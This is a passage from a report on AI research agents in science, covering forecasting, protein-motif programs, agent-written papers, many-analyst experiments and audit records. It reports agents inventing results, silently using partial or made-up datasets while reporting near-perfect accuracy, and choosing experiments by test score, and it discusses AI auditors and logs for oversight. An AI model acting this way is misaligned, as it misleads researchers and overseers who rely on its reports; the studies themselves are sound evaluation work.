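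Smith writes that the agent had no access to the literature on motif discovery, only to the benchmark data and the required input and output. But he also reports that agents in later experiments could search the web, and that they mostly looked up standard algorithms and the known motifs of the proteins in the benchmark. These searches were only about 1% of their tool calls. If the original agents did the same, DALE draws more on published work than "from scratch" suggests, and the agents may have seen some of the answers while developing it.

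The scores that Jin and colleagues gave STELLA and Biomni are evidence at the same level. So is a result for Delta V, a second program from Smith's system. Techno-Science describes Delta V as a combination of existing models that predicts how mutations affect a protein. It ranked first on all five official measures of the ProteinGym benchmark.

### Forecasts and experiments on new data

ERA's forecasts of hospital admissions were first scored on a benchmark and later tested on new data. Each week, dozens of teams forecast COVID-19 admissions in 52 US states and territories for a project coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The project combines these forecasts into an ensemble, which has historically been the most reliable forecast. Each submission gives ranges as well as a central estimate. The scoring rule penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the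 actual outcome, so a lower score is better.

Aygün and colleagues first ran ERA retrospectively on the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA wrote and selected a model using the six weeks before it. Its average error score was 26, about 10% lower than the ensemble's 29. The study used the data available on 1 May 2025, whereas teams forecasting during the season had to work with late and incomplete reports. If the later data included corrections, ERA had an advantage.

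The paper's more striking claim is that 14 ERA models beat the ensemble, but the comparison covers only three weekly forecasting dates. Each model made 624 forecasts (three dates, four time horizons and 52 places), but an unexpected wave of infections in those weeks would have affected hundreds of them at once. ERA also produced at least 34 candidate models, counting 26 hybrids and eight reimplementations of other teams' methods. With so many candidates and so few weeks, some could have beaten the ensemble by luck.

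The live forecasts are better evidence because a search cannot fit its program to hospital admissions that have not happened yet. *Four ways Google Research scientists have been using Empirical Research Assistance* (Google Research, 2026) reports that Google began submitting weekly flu forecasts to the CDC's project in November 2025 and later added COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. Google's forecasts ranked at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. In May 2026, Dorfman and Brenner claimed in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that the forecasts had the best season-average accuracy for all three viruses.

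Both accounts come from Google, and the biostatistician who runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards consults on Google's project. The accounts also differ on RSV. Google Research wrote in April that RSV had no public leaderboard and that it relied on internal analyses, whereas Dorfman and Brenner refer to public leaderboards for all three viruses. Still, the flu and COVID-19 forecasts were made public before the outcomes were known, so they are much harder to distort than the results of a retrospective study.

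Two other uses of ERA also involved data outside its training set. One produced a neural network that estimates atmospheric carbon dioxide every ten minutes from a weather satellite's images. The network learned from sparse measurements by two other instruments, and Google's researchers compared its estimates with measurements from other years and from ground stations. Google Research reports that the comparison confirmed the model but gives no error figures.

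The other concerned a simulated zebrafish that responds to moving stripes. The researchers gave ERA the wiring diagram of the simulated brain, but not the rules that govern its connections. ERA proposed circuits that linked the stripes to the fish's movements and also predicted its responses to new patterns. Because the fish was simulated, the researchers could compare these circuits with the true ones, and they found that ERA recovered the true mechanism when it had the wiring diagram. Neuroscientists who study a real fish can also test a circuit's predictions, but they have no complete answer to compare the circuit with.

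Laboratory evidence is rarer. In his review of related systems, Smith credits Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, with the first therapeutic candidate generated by agents and then validated in cell culture. Robin's agents search the literature and analyse data from laboratory assays. An experiment on cells can refute a hypothesis in a way that a language model acting as a critic cannot, although many substances that work in cell culture fail in people.

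In mathematics the levels of evidence largely coincide, because anyone can check a finished construction. AlphaEvolve equalled or improved on the best known solution for about 75% of more than 50 problems, according to Smith's summary, and set a new record on about 20%. One record was a faster way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices, the first improvement in 56 years. Google's researchers also combined ERA with the reasoning model Gemini Deep Think to derive six solutions for the energy that cosmic strings would radiate. Cosmic strings are hypothetical defects in spacetime, so the solutions can be mathematically correct even if no such strings exist.

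### How much of the success came from the search?

A good program does not prove that the process behind it was good. Smith at first believed that DALE came from the cycle of hypothesis, prediction and test, and Techno-Science explains the system's success in the same way. Smith then tested this by removing parts of the cycle, and the results largely contradicted it.

Smith compared ten versions of the agent, from the full procedure down to a minimal prompt with only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline program and the last attempt. Each version had ten runs of 15 scored attempts. All runs used the same language model, GLM-4.7, and an artificial benchmark of 15 proteins. As a control, he had the model write about 200 programs independently, without feedback on earlier attempts. If the cycle helped, an agent should do better in 15 attempts than the best of 15 independent programs.

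| Approach | Average score after 15 attempts | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 | not compared here |
| No scientific procedure, but full feedback | 0.846 | not compared here |
| Best of 15 independent programs | about 0.846 | about 15 million |
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 | about 111 million |

Seven of the ten versions did no better than programs generated independently from the prompt without the scientific procedure. The full procedure did clearly worse and used seven to eight times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The actual score fell within the agents' predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, usually because the agent had been too optimistic, and the predictions did not improve during a run.

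Before the experiment, Smith had registered a prediction that no reduced version would beat the full one. The result contradicted his prediction and went against his interests, which makes it somewhat more credible. But he used one language model on one problem, and ten runs per version were too few to reliably detect small differences between versions.

The minimal prompt's lead disappeared on more realistic data. On the 53 proteins with real genomic DNA for comparison, the best program from the minimal prompt scored 0.874, the best from the full procedure 0.877, and the best independent program 0.876. High scores on the artificial benchmark could be a warning sign. In one run, the score on real DNA rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept improving its score on the artificial data. Picking the top scorer from a large pool of independent programs could also select a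 bad one, so the problem comes from relying on an imperfect score as well as from repeated revision.

Smith concludes that the agents sampled and recombined what the model had learned in training rather than reasoning their way to new knowledge. One problem is not enough to support that conclusion, and the ERA results are partly evidence against it. Aygün and colleagues compared ERA, limited to 128 programs, with the best of 1,000 independent programs. They used five language models and two tasks, single-cell data and flu forecasting. ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reduced the forecasting error score from 92 to 73.

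The exception was GPT-5 on the single-cell task, where the independent programs were already very good. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ERA's lead on both tasks was smaller than the usual variation between experiments. The comparison also used the validation data on which ERA's search selects its programs. Smith's experiment shows that a lead on such data may not carry over to new data.

The two systems also search differently. ERA keeps every program it has written and can return to any of them, while Smith's agents mostly built on their latest work. When Smith ran three open programs for evolutionary search on his problem, their best results on the real DNA were between 0.85 and 0.87, close to everything else he had tried. A variant of one of them, with added text to frame the problem, produced the study's highest score, 0.882, but that score came from a single program and repeat runs of the variant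 did not match it.

These results matter to anyone who uses the trace to judge a method, because an agent can write a hypothesis, a prediction and an explanation at every step without any of them being the reason the final program works. The evidence for DALE is its performance on proteins not used in its development, and that evidence would be just as good if the agent had written no hypotheses.

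### Research papers written by agents

ERA and Smith's agents worked on problems where solutions could be scored. Much of research can't be scored this way, because it involves deciding which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle the question, and when to give up on an approach. Developers have tried to test whether agents can make these decisions by having them write whole papers and submitting the papers to peer review.

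The best-known example is Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, whose second version devises experiments, runs them and writes the paper, without a template for the code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the system's papers entered double-blind review in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's creators withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. The success rate of one in three applies only to the submitted papers, not to all the papers the system could have produced, and a workshop usually has a lower bar than the main conference. The developer of another system, Zochi, reports that one of its papers was accepted for the main conference of ACL, a leading meeting on language technology. However, people helped to prepare the manuscript, reviewed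 it internally and helped to answer the reviewers.

Acceptance depends partly on chance. In two experiments, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same submissions, and the results imply that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. Kirgis and colleagues add that because generating a paper is cheap, a developer can submit many and report only those accepted.

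They therefore designed a different test, in which they gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions and asked researchers who had written them to review the agent's work. Since the papers were not public, the agent could not look up the findings. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in detail. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle.

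The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the language model, additional computing time for experiments, and full access to a virtual machine and the web. The researchers fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their drafts to be easier to read, but gave no hints about the research questions.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular data paper |
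|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6, reject | 1 out of 6, strong reject |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. The researchers had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, and that a few minor findings were interesting.

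The failures were in judgment. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tested a handful of signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". A separate AI reviewer available to the agent had made much the same criticism, that a negative result for six hand-designed statistics does not rule out others. The agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of looking for a better design. None of its own reviews recommended acceptance, yet it finished with 59% of its budget for model calls unspent.

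Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. In one case, a new experiment seemed to overturn the agent's negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found that the new result was wrong. An overseer who looked only for dishonesty or broken code would have passed both papers.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But when the researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Both questions were about AI, so the result does not transfer directly to biology or medicine. It does suggest that a system can be very good at raising a score people have defined and still be poor at deciding whether a question has been answered.

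### Replication

Other researchers can easily rerun an analysis when its program is published. Smith released DALE with its source code, data and a notebook that reproduces the figures, so others can repeat the comparison with STREME or try DALE on their own proteins. Google released the programs that ERA had found, but in the first round of review, the referees of the *Nature* paper complained that Google had not released the code for the search. They said that without it, they could not reproduce the experiments and scientists could not apply the method to new problems.

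Rerunning a saved program confirms its score, while rerunning the search tests whether the system reliably produces good programs. Results can vary widely between programs, even when the same language model writes them. In Smith's experiment, such independent programs scored from 0.62 to 0.876 on the real DNA. Aygün and colleagues report that repeated ERA runs on the single-cell task gave largely consistent results, but the team that built ERA did those runs and most of the other checks on its results. The CDC forecasting projects are an important exception because the outcomes used for scoring come from hospitals.

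### From research data to patient care

The Medical AI Scientist comes closest to clinical questions, but its evaluation mostly concerns the quality of research plans, code and papers. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 171 cases from 19 medical research tasks, with three published papers per task and three modes of use. The tasks include finding structures in medical images, predicting risks from health records and assessing surgical skill from video.

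Experts who did not know which system wrote each proposal rated the system's ideas higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two modes that call for new ideas, they gave its proposals 4.40 and 4.32 out of 5 for novelty. Its advantage in usefulness was smaller. Language models rated it 3.56 and 3.61, and rated its competitors no higher than 3.44. In the open-ended mode, its code followed the plan about as faithfully as GPT-5's did. In a test of 57 cases, its code ran on the first attempt more often than the other models' code, but code that runs may still give a wrong diagnosis.

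Ten experts also compared its papers with human-written ones from three medical imaging and bioinformatics conferences, without being told which were which. Wu and colleagues conclude that the papers approached the standard of MICCAI, the leading conference of the three. The International Conference on AI Scientists accepted one of the papers after peer review. Part of the evaluation relied on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that scores papers. Kirgis and colleagues used the same tool and found it the most lenient of those available to their agents. It recommended accepting early drafts of the work that human experts later rejected.

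In the example about diabetic eye disease, the system designed a model that sorts retinal images from a public dataset into five grades of severity. A better score on that dataset would not show how the model performs with another clinic's camera, whether it misses patients who need urgent treatment, or whether doctors make better decisions with it.

The other biomedical results are further from use in patient care. ERA's single-cell programs and DALE process laboratory data, and Robin's drug candidate had passed a test in cell culture. The live forecasts are the closest to use in health care. A health department could use them to plan hospital beds or staff, but they predict weekly totals for a state and don't show how to treat individual patients.

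## How much does the answer depend on the method the system happens to choose?

A flu forecast turns out to be right or wrong within weeks, but the hospital group has no such check on its sepsis analysis. If two runs of the agent give different answers, both may look reasonable.

### Seventy-two ways to analyse the same records

A specification is one of the many complete sets of analytical choices that a competent analyst could defend for a dataset. Suppose the group wants to know whether patients with a high marker value develop sepsis more often than others, and only five choices are open.

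| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme marker values | Keep them, drop the top 1%, or cap them at the 99th percentile | 3 |
| Missing marker values | Drop the patient, fill in the median, or estimate the value from other laboratory results | 3 |
| Cut-off for a "high" value | The manufacturer's limit or the hospital's own median | 2 |
| Covariates | Age alone, or age and kidney function | 2 |
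| Model | Logistic regression, or a survival model that also uses the time of onset | 2 |

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 specifications. One more yes-or-no choice, such as whether to exclude patients who had already received antibiotics, would make it 144.

Statisticians can't settle most of these choices from the records alone. An extreme marker value may be a laboratory error or a true reading from a very sick patient. Dropping patients without a marker value does little harm if the values are missing by chance, but it can bias the result if doctors order the test mainly for patients who worry them. A statistician can use her knowledge of the wards to argue for one option, but a colleague can reasonably disagree.

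This freedom is a problem even if the marker is useless. A test with the usual threshold of p < 0.05 has a 5% chance of finding a link where none exists. If someone runs 20 independent tests, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 72 independent tests it would be over 97%.

The 72 sepsis analyses are not independent, because they use the same patients and many differ in only one detail. If 20 analyses overlapped so much that they always agreed, the chance of a false alarm would be 5%, the same as for one test. If their test statistics were normally distributed and every pair had a correlation of 0.9, the chance would be about 16%. Overlap lowers the risk, but at a correlation of 0.9 it is still about three times the 5% implied by the reported p-value.

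*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) explains that a p-value can be invalid even if the analyst ran only one test, because she may have chosen that test after seeing the data. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described this problem as a "garden of forking paths". An agent that reads each output before it writes the next piece of code also chooses its tests after seeing the data.

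### The same prompt, run again

The method can vary even when the instructions stay the same. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six language models a routine task using government records from a Canadian province. The models had to combine the files, calculate how often officials were reappointed, and fit a regression. The researchers ran the task 480 times, ten for each combination of model, prompting style and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

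Identical settings sometimes produced different estimates, even at temperature zero. The estimates formed clusters, which Cui and Alexander trace mainly to data preparation, such as how the code ordered records with the same date or handled missing organisation names. Most runs showed no significant relationship, matching a human analyst's result, but a few showed one. The models could not revise their code after seeing its output, so the experiment covers only part of what an agent does.

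### Thousands of AI analysts on three questions

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, first posted in February 2026) reports a much larger experiment in which agents were free to explore. It included 4,946 analyses of three datasets. The first came from a well-known study in which 29 human teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of this and nine did not. The second came from a randomised trial that tested whether AI assistance made programmers slower. The third was a long-running survey of American voters, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit more closely with their declared ideology.

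For each dataset, the researchers fixed the hypothesis and the estimand (the exact quantity to estimate). The agents decided how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which model to fit. They could run Python and shell commands for up to an hour and had to submit their code, a report and a verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

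Bertran and colleagues also varied the persona, the part of the prompt that told the agent what attitude to take. One persona had the agent stay neutral, one had it believe the hypothesis was probably false, and one had it believe the hypothesis was true. Two others told the agent to search for the technically defensible specification that most favoured the hypothesis. The more extreme of these made favourable evidence the agent's primary goal.

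A separate AI auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run. It checked, among other things, whether the agent had estimated the right quantity, respected the study's design, reported the uncertainty correctly and really produced the numbers in its report. The last check was needed because some agents in pilot runs had invented their results, and others had recalled the published soccer findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor accepted 3,303 runs, or 67%.

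The accepted runs still produced different estimates. In the voter survey, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, and the differences came from identifiable choices, such as how many covariates to include and whether to pool several election years. Estimates from the soccer and programming data varied similarly.

The persona had a large effect on the verdict. In the voter survey, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the most sceptical one. In the programming trial, it was 66 points higher. A difference in expectations without an instruction to search had a modest effect. The choice of model also affected the verdict, particularly for the soccer and programming data.

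The audit narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. It rejected 23% of the neutral runs and 57% of those with the most extreme instructions, which told agents to find favourable evidence by almost any means. The other 43% of those runs passed. Rejection rates also differed by model, from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet may have done better work, but the auditor was also Sonnet 4.5 and may have favoured its own style of analysis.

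### Opposite beliefs, opposite conclusions

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, posted in July 2026 by Miao, Pritchard and Zou, found that a difference in stated belief can be enough to produce different conclusions. They chose four questions on which researchers have disagreed: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas. They gave both the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell either to look for a particular result.

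Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten specifications, with access to the results of all earlier rounds. At the end it chose one of the 100 specifications as its finding. With 20 agents per persona, the experiment produced 160 reports.

On all four questions, the reported results leaned towards the agents' assigned beliefs. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration increased support for welfare, and those with anti-immigration beliefs the reverse. Human teams had shown the same pattern with the same survey data, and the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between the human groups. Measured in Z (the estimate divided by its standard error), the gap was much larger among the agents, at 5.7 compared with 0.6 among the human teams.

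The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still reported opposite effects, though the gap fell from 0.020 to 0.008. At least part of the disagreement therefore came from the choice of analysis.

In the log of all 100 specifications, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round but reacted to them differently. When a simple regression linked immigration to lower support for welfare, an agent with anti-immigration beliefs accepted the link as evidence. An agent with pro-immigration beliefs attributed a nearly identical result to other differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Both reactions are defensible. Over ten rounds, such decisions made the results diverge, and the choice of the final specification widened the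 gap further.

This may explain why beliefs alone mattered less in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, whose agents did not have to fit 100 specifications and pick one. A longer search gives an agent's starting belief more opportunities to influence the result.

Miao and colleagues also had the 160 reports reviewed by an AI built on a different company's model, GPT-5.4, which found no major methodological error in 137 (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics rated each of 40 randomly chosen analyses, and a majority passed 31 (78%). Before the review, another agent had corrected the statistical errors it found in the reports, so these rates do not measure the agents' unaided work. The human reviewers also agreed only weakly with one another, which suggests that experts do not share a clear standard for what counts as a major error.

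### Choices that a fixed list leaves out

Researchers usually study such disagreements by listing analytical choices and recording what each analyst chose. If the list omits a choice, they will underestimate how much the analyses could vary. Miao and colleagues named seven kinds of choice in advance and asked their agents to vary them, while Bertran and colleagues let the agents work freely and sorted their decisions afterwards.

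Balaji and colleagues tried to build the list from the analyses themselves. Their tool, ForkSCOPE, uses language models to break each script into individual decisions and to merge those that have the same effect on the data. It then groups competing options into forks, treating two options as competing if one analyst could not sensibly do both in the same script. People review the cases that the software cannot resolve.

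The researchers applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the soccer analyses from *Many AI Analysts* and 19 by human teams. It found 317 forks, most of which only a few analyses reached. To find the forks that most divided the analysts, they calculated the effective number of options, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of analyses that chose option i. A fork that splits evenly between two options scores 2, and one that splits 90 to 10 scores about 1.2. Seventeen forks scored above 1.5 and appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses.

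Balaji and colleagues compared the most common decision points with the curated list from the earlier study and found that 60% were not on it, including several that more than half of the analyses had reached. A third of the 1,120 decisions extracted from the agents' work also fit none of the 21 categories in a broader scheme.

A common choice does not necessarily change the answer. The choice most strongly linked to the verdict was how to calculate standard errors, which most analysts list anyway. But the treatment of players with no skin-tone rating, and of those rated mid-scale, also had a statistically significant link to the verdict, and someone listing choices in advance could easily overlook such details. Balaji and colleagues also cite a case from the earlier study in which an unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

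These links are correlations, since nobody assigned the choices at random. Even with 36 forks as predictors, the statistical model explained only 29% of the variation in verdicts on data held back for testing, and 8% of the variation in effect size. Rebuilding the map by grouping the same options again gave between about 281 and 317 forks. The common forks were more stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached in one build appeared again in an independent one.

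### A sound analysis can still be a selected one

A validity check tests whether an analysis is acceptable, but it cannot reveal how many other acceptable analyses someone discarded before submitting this one. Suppose all 72 sepsis specifications would pass review, but only six of them link the marker to sepsis. If each run picks a specification at random, a user who wants a positive result will need 12 runs on average to get one. Each run in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so the user would spend about $20.

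She does not have to intend to deceive anyone. If the first analysis finds no link, she may suspect a mistake and ask the agent to check how it handled missing values, whereas she might have accepted a positive result without checking it. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) warn that agents speed up a familiar failure, the production of plausible analyses chosen for their positive results. A record of the discarded runs would help an overseer detect this selection, and a plan written before anyone sees the data would leave less room for it.

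Review by other AI systems may not reduce the differences between estimates that come from the choice of method. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund, then revised their work after receiving written reviews from other AI systems. Although 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, the spread of their estimates stayed almost the same.

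The agents' answers converged only after the agents had read the five highest-rated reports, and much of this convergence was imitation. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. An overseer who saw only the final reports could mistake copying for independent confirmation.

### Human teams also disagree

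One reply is that human analysts' answers also depend on the methods they choose. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports that 457 researchers reanalysed claims from 100 published studies, one claim per study, with at least five researchers working independently on each. Of their 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly were no more likely to agree with the original results.

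This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks disagreement between runs proves the agents are incompetent. It also sets a more realistic standard, since the hospital's statistician would have reported only one of the 72 specifications too. But human teams are slow and expensive. A study of finance researchers, which Gao and Xiao used as their model, took 343 people and about 27 years of combined work. One person with an agent can now produce a comparable number of analyses in a day and publish the one she prefers.

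Agents may also disagree too little. In the stock-market experiment, all 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, though the wording of their instructions may have encouraged this. Among the human teams, 58% had calculated relative changes, which no agent did. The choice of method also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one kind of statistic, and every agent running on Claude Opus used another. If the hospital group runs one model 50 times and gets similar answers, the agreement may be due more to that model's usual method than to the marker.

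### Showing the whole spread

Easy repetition can also expose the spread of results instead of hiding it. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of the choices they consider defensible and report all the results, often as a specification curve, which orders the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. If 60 of the 72 sepsis analyses found a higher risk with a high marker value, and all 12 exceptions used the hospital's own median as the cut-off, the researchers would know that their conclusion depended on the cut-off and hardly at all on the treatment of outliers.

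Gao and Xiao built a system that tests how much a published paper's conclusion depends on its analytical choices. One agent lists the possible choices, and a second decides which are valid and fixes the statistical test before anyone has seen an estimate. A third runs the combinations, and a fourth checks the code. They applied the system to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper, and counted how often the published conclusion held, meaning that the effect kept its direction and had p < 0.05. The rate ranged from zero for two papers to 78% for one outcome in another. In one case, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the paper's own definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative.

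A multiverse can also show how unusual a particular result is. Miao and colleagues define the m-value of a reported result t₀ as

m = 2 × min{ P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀) }

where T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that passed review. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data, whereas an m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines new analyses. For the immigration question, the researchers used 4,392 specifications that their agents had produced. The central 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents did.

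Of 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same pool. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with selective reporting. However, the 897 analyses came from only 42 teams, and about a fifth used model types the agents never tried, so some may be unusual only compared with the agents' analyses.

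The result of a multiverse depends on which options someone decides to include. In the study of management papers, the agents proposed 1,857 options, of which the validating agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three papers, it rejected a choice that the authors had based their main result on. The authors might well disagree, and running more specifications would not settle the disagreement. A multiverse also cannot include a choice that nobody proposed, so the gaps that Balaji and colleagues found in fixed lists matter here.

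Percentages from a multiverse also depend on how finely people divide the options. If the hospital group added two more outlier rules nearly identical to the existing ones, the 72 specifications would become 120 with hardly any new information. Switching between options may also change the question being answered. In the stock-market data, trading volume rose by about 6% a year when agents measured it in dollars and fell by almost 5% when they counted shares. Both results can be correct, and their average would mean little.

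Agreement across a multiverse does not make a conclusion true, because every specification uses the same data. If the hospital's staff routinely record the onset of sepsis several hours late, all 72 analyses will have the wrong times. Specifications can also share an error when the data are accurate. If poor kidney function raises both the marker and the risk of sepsis, the 36 sepsis analyses that adjust only for age will exaggerate the marker's own contribution. So although 71% of the accepted specifications in the immigration study gave a negative estimate, this doesn't mean there is a 71% chance that immigration reduces support for welfare.

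## What must an overseer record and read to know what the system did?

A multiverse shows how much an answer could have varied, but an overseer also needs to know what the agent did in the run that produced it. Suppose the sepsis agent reports that patients with a high marker value have twice the usual risk of sepsis. During the run, it tried nine specifications and reported one. It also left out 310 patients who had received antibiotics before their blood sample, and it ran a script, from a downloaded software package, which sent a file to an outside server. An overseer could look for these events in five kinds of record.

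| Record | What it would show of this run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The estimate and the method as the agent describes it | The other eight specifications, the 310 patients, the outside server |
| Written reasoning | Why the agent left out the patients, if it wrote down a reason | Reasons that the agent did not write down, or that differ from those it gave |
| Generated code | The exact rule for leaving out patients | Whether this version ran, and on which file |
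| Log of the agent's actions | Each command with its output, including all nine specifications | What the script did after the agent started it |
| Operating system's record | Every program started, file opened and server contacted | What the calculations mean |

Some of this evidence will be lost unless someone saves it. The agent may overwrite its script a dozen times, and the last version does not show how earlier ones treated the data. Each time the agent runs the script, the harness therefore has to save the code, its output, and a copy or fingerprint of the input file.

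### What a final report leaves out

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only the most flattering measure of success, and using test results to decide which experiment to report. In every experiment, the systems had to write a program that works out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers invented this task so that the language models could not have seen it in training.

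To test how the systems chose benchmarks, the researchers offered each one 20 datasets and asked it to pick four. The names did not indicate difficulty, but the systems could see the best previous score on each dataset. The AI Scientist made 47% of its selections from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the researchers withheld the scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its selections, although the order changed from run to run.

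To test for data leakage, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a program that had not trained on that data should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and four of those runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the change. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

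The test for flattering measures used two equally valid measures of accuracy, one of which gave a lower figure because the researchers had planted errors in the labels. The systems did not consistently prefer the higher figure. In all 20 runs in which the prompt listed a given measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, whether or not it gave the higher figure. The AI Scientist sometimes replaced both with a measure of its own.

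The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to report. The researchers gave each system five finished experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The AI Scientist picked that experiment in 82% of trials before the swap and 32% after it. In 49% of trials after the swap, it picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results, which it had never done before. Agent Laboratory's rate of picking the best experiment fell less, from 79% to 44%. A system that selects on test scores reports inflated results, but a reader who sees only the reported experiment can't tell how the system selected it.

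### How much logs and code help

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify every project twice, first using only the paper and then using the logs and code as well.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Faults caught | False alarms | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults caught | False alarms |
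|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering measure | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

"Faults caught" is the share of faulty projects that the auditor flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound projects that it flagged. Guessing would be 50% accurate, so the papers were almost no help to the auditor. With the logs and code, it did much better on all four faults, though it still misjudged between a fifth and a third of the projects.

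The improvement for data leakage is the largest but the hardest to interpret. Neither system had leaked data, so the researchers inserted the fault by changing the code and adjusting the logs to match. If they left the papers as they were, an auditor with only the paper had nothing to find. An inserted fault may also be easier to spot in code than one that arises during a run. Luo and colleagues give p < 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements, but the percentages in the table imply p-values of about 0.001 to 0.002 for benchmark choice and selection on test results, which is still good evidence that the extra records help. The experiment doesn't separate the value of the logs from that of the code, and newer models may be better auditors.

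An auditor's alarms are less reliable in practice than an accuracy of 80% suggests, because real faults are probably rarer than one project in two. Suppose a hospital audits 1,000 runs, of which 100 leak data. An auditor that catches 83% of the faults and raises false alarms on 22% of the sound runs will flag 83 faulty runs and 0.22 × 900 = 198 sound ones. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.10 × 0.83) / (0.10 × 0.83 + 0.90 × 0.22) = 0.083 / 0.281 ≈ 30%

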